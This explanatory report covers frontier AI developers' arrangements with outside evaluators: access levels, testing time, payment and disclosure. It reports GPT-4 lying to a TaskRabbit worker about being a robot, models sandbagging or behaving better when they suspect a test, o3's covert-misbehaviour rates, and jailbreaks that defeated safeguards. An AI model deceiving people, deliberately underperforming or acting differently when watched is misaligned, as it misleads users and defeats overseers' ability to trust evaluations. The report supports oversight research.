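# How frontier AI developers use outside evaluators: who gets access, how much, and what is disclosed

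## What outside evaluators do and what access means

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Before they release a new model, they test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. They publish some of the results in a system card (Google calls it a model card), a document that accompanies the model and describes its tests and safeguards. Since 2022, some developers have also let outside evaluators run their own tests, often in the last weeks or days before release. These evaluators are government institutes, nonprofits and specialist companies that the developer neither owns nor runs. The arrangement depends on the companies' willingness to cooperate, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) pointed out, so its terms vary considerably between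 developers.

### Why developers let outsiders in, and what they test

Developers have practical reasons to use outside evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), safety tests inform decisions about whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards go with it, and what the next round of safety training should work on. A company that leaves all of this to its own staff may miss its own mistakes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives that as one reason for outside testing, along with the hope that it will make the company's safety claims more believable. Rishi Sunak, who founded Britain's testing institute as prime minister, said in an interview quoted in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

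Outsiders may also know things that the company does not. Governments hold secret information about weapons and the people who want them. An evaluator that works with several developers can develop expertise that no single company has a commercial reason to build. Apollo Research, which specializes in AI deception, makes this argument for its own role.

The tests cover a fairly standard set of subjects. For cyberattacks, evaluators often hide a string of text (the "flag") in a target computer system and see whether the model can break in and find it. For biological and chemical weapons, they use questions written by specialists, and sometimes studies that compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a search engine. For autonomous action, they give the model long computer tasks to do on its own. For deception, they want to know what the model will do as well as what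 it can do, so they usually build a situation in which the model could gain by hiding something and count how often it does so. Evaluators also attack the model's safeguards, looking for prompts that get past refusals and filters.

An outside evaluation does not certify that a system is safe. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) described the science as too new to give confident assurance of safety. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, still found many open questions about the science and about the evaluators' independence.

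### The evaluators

- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside the British government, tests leading models before and after release. Until February 2025 it was the AI Safety Institute.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. That title is also the centre's latest name (CAISSI), new in autumn 2026.
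- METR, a US nonprofit formerly known as ARC Evals, studies what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them.
- Apollo Research, in *About Apollo*, describes its subject as scheming, meaning AI systems that covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. It is now a public benefit corporation and also makes a tool for monitoring AI agents.
- SecureBio measures biological skills that bear on biosecurity. Its best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers the tacit knowledge that people normally pick up in a laboratory.
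- Irregular, a security company formerly named Pattern Labs, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
- FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, looks for ways to break models' safeguards.
- Gray Swan, a company, runs public contests in which people try to make models misbehave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the results of its safety tests model by model.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, builds tools for examining how AI models behave and what goes on inside them.

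### Seven questions about any arrangement

Two developers can both write "external testing" in a system card and mean very different things. Seven questions bring out most of the difference.

1. Whom does the developer admit? In most cases the developer chooses, so an evaluator that hopes for another invitation has a reason to stay on good terms.

2. When does testing start? Findings can change a release only if they arrive before it. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that even the finished model is too late a starting point, because recent incidents had arisen much earlier in development, and it called for evaluators inside the companies with an employee's access.

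3. How long does it last? The AI Security Institute reckoned that a light round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including checks and the report. Full testing by human experts can take several weeks.

4. Which version of the model do evaluators get? Often it is a checkpoint, a copy saved at some point in training, and the released model may differ from it. The version may come with its safeguards or without them.

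5. What non-public information comes with it? This could be the company's own test results or a description of the training data. Evaluators have secrets too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that they need to keep their test questions private, since a test loses its value if the answers find their way into training. On the other side, METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a system of six confidentiality levels, with codenames for unreleased models.

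6. Who pays? OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or free use of its models. It says that no payment depends on the result, and some assessors decline. METR takes no money from AI companies but does use large amounts of free model access. Taxpayers fund the government bodies: the AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, while ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the American centre's allocation at $10 million.

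7. Who controls publication? Contract excerpts that OpenAI published require evaluators to get written approval before they publish, and treat whatever an unreleased model produces as confidential. The company says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The same right would let a company remove a finding it disliked, and readers could not tell the difference unless someone disclosed the cuts.

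### What a failed test shows, and how access changes it

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to break into a test network. Getting in shows that the model has the ability, but failing doesn't show that it lacks it. The model may have refused, or the evaluator may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. It may have recognised the test and deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging. It may also succeed only once in five hundred tries, and the evaluator stopped at fifty. Each kind of access helps to rule out a different reason for failure. A dangerous ability that testing misses is a false negative, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues for deeper access largely because it makes false negatives rarer.

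An evaluator with black-box access can only send prompts and read the answers. This is enough to find obvious weaknesses, but an evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on their skill at drawing out the model's full abilities. It also depends on chance. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. A model with a 1% success rate has about a 37% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row, and about a 5% chance of failing 300. An evaluator can therefore miss a rare success that could appear after release, when users may make millions of attempts.

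A safeguards-off version of a model lets evaluators test capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide. Developers make one by training the model to answer any request, harmful or not, or by turning off the filters that screen prompts and answers. When the ordinary model refuses to help with a pathogen, the evaluator learns about the safeguard but not how much the model knows about biology. Not knowing this becomes dangerous if somebody later finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the safeguards. The AI Security Institute therefore asks for both versions, the ordinary one to test the safeguards and the other to test what the model can do without them.

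A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, helps to explain its failures. An evaluator who can read it may see that the model misunderstood the task, decided to get it wrong, or speculated that it was being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment, run jointly with OpenAI, that measured how such speculation affects the behaviour of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages about being tested from the model's reasoning raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A good result may therefore be partly due to the model noticing the test, and an evaluator who sees only answers cannot check for this. To run the experiment, the researchers had to be able to edit the reasoning as well as read it.

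Fine-tuning is further training on examples that the evaluator chooses. It can bring out behaviour that earlier safety training had suppressed, and so gives a better estimate of the most a model could do. Charnock and colleagues think it especially valuable where customers can fine-tune the model or download and alter it. They class it as grey-box access, which gives less than a full view of the model's internals. Grey-box access also includes log-probabilities, the model's numerical scores for each possible next word or word fragment. These help an evaluator estimate how likely a rare dangerous answer is without waiting for the model to produce one.

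White-box access lets an evaluator see a model's internals, including its activations, which are the numbers it computes on its way to an answer. An evaluator can use these to build a probe, which detects a particular internal state. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 and withheld from the public. According to Apollo Research, the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested 0.8% of the time, while the internal analysis found unspoken suspicion at a rate of 6.5%. A probe can be wrong, but the gap suggests that evaluators miss a lot if they only read the chain of thought.

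Those were the developer's own researchers. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) the company does not release. Companies fear that anyone with such access could steal the weights. Charnock and colleagues propose having evaluators work on site or through an interface that leaves the weights on the company's servers.

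Evaluators can learn things from internal documents that they can't learn by prompting the model, such as whether the company's own tests found something worse. The least a company can disclose is an assurance about its results, as when OpenAI attested to METR in 2025 that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Full reports and transcripts would let the evaluator judge the quality of the internal tests. Sometimes reviewing the documents is more useful than testing. For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its fine-tuning experiments because few organizations beyond the big labs have the equipment to repeat them.

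### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues sort these kinds of access into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before. They had in mind the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't spell out what that means.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
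| Model access | Prompts and answers before release; checkpoints; safeguards-off versions; chain of thought; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; control over how the model picks its words; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Full access to activations and other internals; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator sets; direct access to the filters |
| Information | Outline of training topics; system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and tools; assertions about internal tests; list of safeguards and their measured performance | Tool configurations and run settings; detailed account of internal test methods | Breakdown of training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on staff access |
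| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| When suitable | Minor updates, or new models of low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step-changes in capability, release decisions that depend on the results, or cases where privacy tools make white-box access safe |

AL1 is more demanding than its description as "black-box" access with "minimal information" suggests. The paper's text also describes this level as giving evaluators "minimal time", but its table lists at least 20 business days, which is adequate for most evaluations under the EU code. Developers have often given a week or less, so much real testing falls short of AL1 on time alone.

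The paper describes AL2 as "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today and treats AL3 as experimental. Apollo Research wants companies to go further by giving evaluators activations by default wherever there is reason to suspect that a model is sandbagging or aware of being tested. It also wants evaluators to have the same access as a company's own testers, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary. Apollo would be one of the evaluators to benefit from such a rule, but the Mythos Preview figures are a fair argument for it.

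### An invented example

This example is invented, including the names. Halden AI is about to release a model and invites one evaluator, Wren Lab, a nonprofit that tests models for cyberattack ability. Wren gets access 15 business days before the launch and has nine days to test. It receives a checkpoint two weeks older than the final model, with safeguards on at first and off for the last four days, and sees only summaries of the model's chain of thought. Halden shares the system prompt and a one-line assurance that its own cyber tests point to the same conclusion as Wren's. Halden pays Wren no fee but lets it use the model for free. The contract makes Wren's report subject to Halden's approval, and Halden removes a paragraph about the filters.

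Wren gives the version without safeguards 40 attempts at its hardest task, a break-in across several linked machines, and all 40 fail. Halden writes in its system card that outside testers found the model unable to carry out complex attacks.

Wren's evidence supports a weaker claim. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 13% chance of failing 40 times in a row. Wren had only four days to find good prompts and tools for the version it tested, and could not fine-tune it. If the model had decided to hold back, the summaries of its chain of thought might not have shown it. The released model also had two more weeks of training than the version Wren tested. The arrangement falls short of AL1 on both time and chain-of-thought access, but a reader of the system card could learn that only if Halden chose to include the terms.

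## The first arrangements, 2022 to 2024

### ARC Evals tests GPT-4 and Claude

Outside testing for dangerous autonomy began with two models released in March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. ARC Evals, then a team at a small nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and now known as METR, tested both. In August 2022, OpenAI had started recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4, and it gave ARC early access as part of that effort.

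ARC wanted to know whether a model could keep itself running without human help. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls this "autonomous replication and adaptation", which means acquiring resources, copying itself and coping with new obstacles. A model that could do all this might be very hard to shut down. METR argued on its early website that a company should not decide alone whether to release a model it has made if that model poses a significant risk of global catastrophe.

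A language model only produces text, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that ran the model's commands, showed it the results and let it delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then tested it on parts of the larger problem, such as carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up another language model on a new server, and hiring people online for small jobs. In the best-known episode, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The testers had told the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

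That story became much better known than the reassuring overall result. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 reported that ARC had found the model ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown in the real world.

ARC reached this result with limited access, though. It could not fine-tune the model, and it never had the version that OpenAI released. The released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and OpenAI acknowledged that both improvements were relevant to the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote in the system card that ARC still had to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning "before a reliable judgment" was possible. It published the system card along with the model, before ARC had done those experiments.

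ARC Evals first published a report on these methods later in 2023. For it, Kinniment and colleagues built four simple agents from language models and gave them 12 tasks, of which the agents completed only the easiest. The researchers warned that their tests could not rule out dangerous autonomy in the next generation of models, and that further training might make existing models considerably more competent.

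When ARC Evals (since renamed METR) introduced that report, it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "public partnerships", and many people came to think of it as the labs' auditor. By May 2024, METR had issued a correction saying that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It called the tests informal pilots or research collaborations. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, had no right or duty to share its findings outside the labs, and had no formal agreement that those findings would affect a release. It also said it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. The first outside tests therefore score poorly on most of the seven questions in the previous section, and METR was more candid about these shortcomings than either company had been.

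### What the companies promised in 2023

Governments took up the idea of outside testing within months. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reported that this was the first time all of them had committed to let outside experts test their systems before release.

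In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), AI companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming", which means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses. They agreed to pay significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication, and bias. They also agreed to publish a report with each significant new model, including results on dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to disclose them. These commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a new model that only matched GPT-4 was not covered. PBS noted at the time that the commitments didn't detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. They also set no minimum for how much time or access outside testers would get.

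Red-teaming is also a weaker commitment than evaluation, and a company could honour the White House text with red-teaming alone. In red-teaming, a handful of specialists, such as bioengineers, typically each spend some hours trying to provoke bad answers in whatever way occurs to them. The kind of outside evaluation METR had in mind uses standardized tests that take thousands of hours to build and are run by people practised in drawing out what a model can do.

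The companies' promises to Britain are harder to establish precisely, because the main evidence for them is what politicians said. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models, according to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). On the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to work together on testing new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, called the agreement historic.

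The session produced the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement that contains no such promise. The companies present included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. They and the governments "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. Governments acknowledged that they had a growing role in making sure external evaluations take place. Britain said that its new AI Safety Institute (the present UK AISI) would try to have its tests ready for the models of 2024. No company committed to giving a particular body access to a particular model by a particular date. In the press release, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic welcomed the institute but did not offer it access.

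There may well have been a spoken understanding that went further. Sunak's account was specific, and the companies did not publicly dispute it. But because the terms were never published, nobody could later show that a company had broken them.

### The picture in spring 2024

The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter, summarizing reporting by Politico, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all failed to share their models with UK AISI before release. Only Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, had done so. METR, a nonprofit, lists no evaluation in partnership with a developer between March 2023 and August 2024, a gap of almost 17 months in which Anthropic released Claude 3 and OpenAI released GPT-4o.

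The companies' own safety policies committed them to very little here:

- OpenAI had written in February 2023 that it was important for efforts like its own to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. Its later Preparedness Framework promised independent audits of its risk scorecard, but no outside testing of a model before release.
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy brought up external audits only among its early thoughts on safeguards for a future, more dangerous class of model.
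- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said the company would explore how to involve independent third parties "appropriately".

All three companies used outside red-teamers, as did Meta, but the kind of testing that ARC Evals had piloted had mostly lapsed.

### Google DeepMind's unnamed testers

Google DeepMind was the exception, so its arrangements show what good practice looked like in early 2024. It let outside groups, apparently including UK AISI, test Gemini 1.0 Ultra and then Gemini 1.5 Pro before release. The groups testing 1.0 Ultra got a system with safety training and filters in place, and they could not fine-tune it.

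Access to Gemini 1.5 Pro was somewhat better. According to Google's technical report on the model, testers had black-box access to a February 2024 checkpoint for "a number of weeks", through a chat window and an interface for automated testing. They could turn the safety filters down or off. Google picked groups from universities, civil society and business for their expertise in subjects such as cyberattacks, societal harms, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and paid them for their time. The groups chose their own methods. Some probed the model by hand and described what they saw, while others built automated tests and reported numbers. Some worked full time and others worked one to three days a week. They checked in regularly with Google's teams, which commented on where the testing should go next.

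Several weeks of access was generous, and switching off the filters helped. But the model still refused requests because of its safety training, and without fine-tuning the testers had no good way around those refusals.

The larger weakness was disclosure. Google did not name the groups in its report, so outsiders could not judge their competence or ask them whether the summary was fair. It published only high-level results for 1.5 Pro and almost nothing for 1.0 Ultra. ARC Evals had worse access to GPT-4, but OpenAI named it and listed in some detail what it had lacked, so readers could judge how far to trust the result.

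### Why companies held back

Developers worried that outsiders with early access might leak a product's features and release date, or embarrassing examples of the model misbehaving. Deeper access also raised the fear of theft. Outside testing took work, too. Anthropic said that its collaboration with METR had needed "significant science and engineering support", and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". At least one lab employee thought that outsiders were slow, and that the company's own staff were far better at drawing out what a model could do.

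The worry about leaks is real, though it applies equally to the red-teamers whom the companies were already letting in. On the engineering burden, someone who had worked on METR's side of the Anthropic project said that Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models just when METR needed a steady connection, and that both organizations were growing so fast that the contact people kept changing. By this account, giving an evaluator access takes very little work once the setup exists. That seems right for ordinary prompting and for a version without safety filters, which a company needs for its own tests anyway. It is less obviously right for fine-tuning or white-box access.

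The companies may have been more skilled than outsiders at testing their own models. That skill would be a reason to help outside evaluators with prompts, tools and internal results, but it would not solve the problem that the public has only the company's word for the results.

METR was short of staff and could not promise thorough tests at short notice for every leading lab. SecureBio wanted to test models for biological risk before release, but would have had to arrange this with each company separately. One suggestion from the METR side was a voluntary rule of thumb that once ten people at a lab can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. No company publicly adopted it.

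### The August 2024 agreements

Access improved over the summer. Anthropic gave UK AISI the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June. METR worked with OpenAI on GPT-4o in August and on o1-preview in September, when it had only days to do the work.

On August 29 the US AI Safety Institute (today's CAISI) announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for the institute to receive each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute would do research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

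The agreements were a real advance on Bletchley because they named the companies and the agency and specified what would be shared. They were still voluntary. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding, and NIST announced no minimum testing period or power to delay a release. Google, Meta and xAI were not part of the announcement.

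### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The first published results came that autumn. The two governments' institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, and then OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) described the Sonnet testing as the first of its kind. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two discussed methods and interpretation with each other. They gave each company their findings before release and published them afterwards, about four weeks later for Sonnet and two weeks later for o1.

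Both rounds covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and the Sonnet round also covered safeguards. For o1, the US institute brought in specialists from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security, help that a nonprofit would struggle to get.

In most of the tests the model worked as an agent. It received a task and a set of software tools, proposed a command, saw the result, and continued until it succeeded or ran out of steps. Before the real run, the staff used a separate set of practice tasks to find and fix faulty prompts and tools. Many scores are "Pass@10", the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. This measure suits hacking because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked and try again if it didn't.

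The main numbers come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Each round compares the evaluated model with the best of several models already on the market. Details of the tests changed between the two rounds, so the results are best read separately.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best existing model | o1 | Best existing model |
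|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models (100% = best human improvement) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Several of these gaps are too small to be meaningful. On the 40 public challenges, the difference between 32.5% and 35% is one task, 13 solved instead of 14. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 in its own round and 14 when the US institute ran it again for comparison with o1. The UK's apprentice level had only about a dozen tasks.

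The clearest new ability was in cryptography, where o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three that none of them did. According to the per-task results in the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), o1 solved one of those three in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in only one. An evaluator who stopped after five attempts would have had a better than even chance of missing the last one.

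Only the US institute published biology results. Sonnet mostly scored well below human experts on its multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. When given software for analysing DNA and protein sequences, Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on questions about those sequences, so testing it without the tools would have underestimated its ability. According to the technical report on Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the questions did not cover biological weapons knowledge, so they give only indirect evidence about the danger that worried people most.

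The US institute tried publicly available jailbreaks on Sonnet and got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. UK AISI, which also used some private jailbreaks, routinely got past them. Both noted that other companies' models had the same weakness, and that a developer may have further protections outside the model. NIST's account does not mention any changes Anthropic made in response.

Both reports warn against taking the results as a sign that a model is safe or fit for release. The institutes had limited time and spent much less on each task than a person would cost, so they expected real users to get more out of the models. They had also tuned their agents for the Sonnet models in the first round, which makes the comparison with OpenAI's models a little unfair.

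The o1 round had a worse problem because OpenAI supplied an early version that lacked some of the safety measures planned for release and often made errors when calling tools or formatting its answers. Nearly two years after GPT-4, with formal agreements and two governments involved, evaluators were again testing a different version from the one the public would get. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from mistakes, but they thought a version better at using tools might score higher on many of the tests. UK AISI concluded that it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's hacking ability in the time it had.

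## How long evaluators had, September 2024 to spring 2026

Like UK AISI, METR ran short of time in late 2024. It had OpenAI's o1-preview for six days that September. Over the next year and a half, outside evaluators typically got between three days and three weeks with a new model. Every documented testing period was shorter than the 20 business days named in both the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from the same year.

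### The documented periods

Some companies and evaluators give the date when access began, from which readers can work out how long before release the evaluator got the model. Others give the number of days the testing lasted. These two periods can differ a lot, because an evaluator who gets a model seven days before launch also needs time to analyse the results and write them up, and the company needs time to react.

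The table's periods for GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.6 come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, METR's report and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, provides the others and the date METR first got GPT-5, quoting system cards and evaluators' reports. The blogger did the research with an AI model and only spot-checked it, so those entries are less certain. A week counts as five business days unless exact testing dates are known.

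| Model and release | Evaluator | Access or testing began | Gap before release | Reported testing period | Business days | Share of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, Sept 12, 2024 | METR | Sept 3 | 9 days | Sept 3–9 | 5 | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 2025 | METR | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | About a week | 5 | 25% |
| GPT-4.5, Feb 27, 2025 | METR | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 7 days | 5 | 25% |
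| o3 and o4-mini, April 16, 2025 | METR | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 15 days or three weeks | 10–15 | 50–75% |
| GPT-5, Aug 7, 2025 | METR | July 10 | 28 days | Three weeks | 15 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sept 29, 2025 | UK AISI | Sept 22 | 7 days | Less than a week | At most 5 | At most 25% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Nov 19, 2025 | METR | Nov 4 | 15 days | Two weeks | 10 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 24, 2025 | UK AISI | Nov 13 | 11 days | 8 days | 6 | 30% |
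| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | One-week window | 5 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 5, 2026 | UK AISI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 3 working days | 3 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | One-week window | 5 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Jan 24 | 12 days | Undisclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | April 2 | At most 28 days | April 2–9 | 6 | 30% |

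OpenAI reported in its system card that METR had 15 days with o3, while METR reported three weeks. The figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days, but it did not say so. The length of an access period can also overstate the work done in it. CAISI had Opus 4.5 for a week, which included "at least 2–3 days" of red-teaming.

METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI never had much more than a week with any of the three Claude models. Anthropic described the Sonnet 4.5 arrangement as "fairly short notice" with a "very rapid turnaround", and Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 also had one week. These figures don't establish that OpenAI gave evaluators more time than Anthropic did, because the evaluators differ along with the companies. The table has no government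 testing period for an OpenAI model and only one METR period for an Anthropic model.

The 20-day yardstick also has limits. The first four periods in the table predate the EU Code. The AEF-1 figure is for "substantially novel systems", and METR considered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an incremental improvement on GPT-5, so ten business days may have been reasonable for that model. That is harder to argue for the three days UK AISI had with Opus 4.6, which had reached the ceiling of all Anthropic's current cyber tests.

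Undisclosed periods are a bigger obstacle to comparison. miclchen's timeline leaves out the many models that outsiders tested for an unstated length of time. A company that discloses three days therefore looks worse than one that gave its evaluators one day and published nothing. Google DeepMind appears only with the "number of weeks" it gave testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Meta and xAI do not appear. The gaps also make trends hard to read, since a run of short periods could mean that companies were giving less time or that they had become more open about it. The reported periods also omit the number of people involved, and three days of work by ten people may be worth more than two weeks by one.

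### The dispute over OpenAI's testing time

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. They said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days for evaluations, and that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeated the newspaper's comparison with GPT-4, which testers had six months to evaluate, and quoted a current tester who said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

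When a journalist asked about the story the following week, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, but a policy can't show how long testers had with any particular model.

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini five days after the Financial Times story. METR wrote that it had tested them in a "relatively short time" and with only simple agent scaffolds (programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in steps). TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported this as a concern about the time METR had been given. According to a later clarification, which appears in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, METR had not meant to suggest it had less time for o3 than for o1. This fits the known access periods, which were six days for o1-preview and at least fifteen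 for o3.

METR had seven days with GPT-4.5, which supports the claim that some testers got only days. The claim that testing time was cut from six months is weaker for outside evaluators, because the experts who spent months on GPT-4 were probing early versions of it. For OpenAI's own staff, the change may well have been as large as the newspaper's sources said, but the periods in the table don't show whether it was.

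### What evaluators lose when time is short

Evaluators who have three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses by running existing tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, such evaluators usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones, build scaffolds suited to the model or re-run tests that failed.

The most direct effect of short access is that evaluators may miss a model's best performance. METR found that o1-preview and o1-mini did no better on its tasks than the best public model it had evaluated, but it could not confidently set an upper limit on their abilities. A large share of the failures looked fixable with more work on the scaffold. METR had eight business days with o1-mini and five with o1-preview, and spent part of that time learning how to run a new kind of model. It also expected more effort to raise o3's scores. A low score after a few days is therefore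 weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially when the model works differently from its predecessors, which is also when a reliable warning matters most.

Evaluators also need time to read transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a test. METR used an AI monitor to review the reasoning from 789 runs of GPT-5. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it examined only 81 runs and drew no confident conclusions because the sample was so small. Lack of time may not have been the only reason it examined fewer. The connection that let METR see the model's reasoning lacked "zero data retention", a guarantee that OpenAI would keep no copy of what passed through it. An evaluator with secret test questions has reason to limit its use of such a connection.

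The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation also shows how little of a two-week period may be usable. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025, and a second one on November 7. On November 11 it learned that the second would count as final, and a day later that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14. All results in the published report date from after the bug notice, except those METR says came from an early checkpoint, so the main results in the first draft came from at most three business days of testing. The earlier days still helped METR prepare, but it did not manage a clean comparison between its own scaffold and OpenAI's.

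Longer evaluation periods also have drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues note that longer periods take up company staff time, can delay a release, and may leave evaluators testing a version that changes considerably before launch. The last problem is serious, but starting on an early checkpoint and repeating the most important tests on the final one would do much to solve it. Deeper access, such as to log-probabilities, can partly compensate for a short period. Extra documents help less, because evaluators may not have time to read them.

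### What OpenAI told METR about GPT-5

METR had three weeks with GPT-5, one of the longest documented periods, and received much more information than in earlier evaluations. It wanted to know whether the model could speed up AI research more than tenfold, strategically mislead its developers or sabotage their work, or survive and spread without human control.

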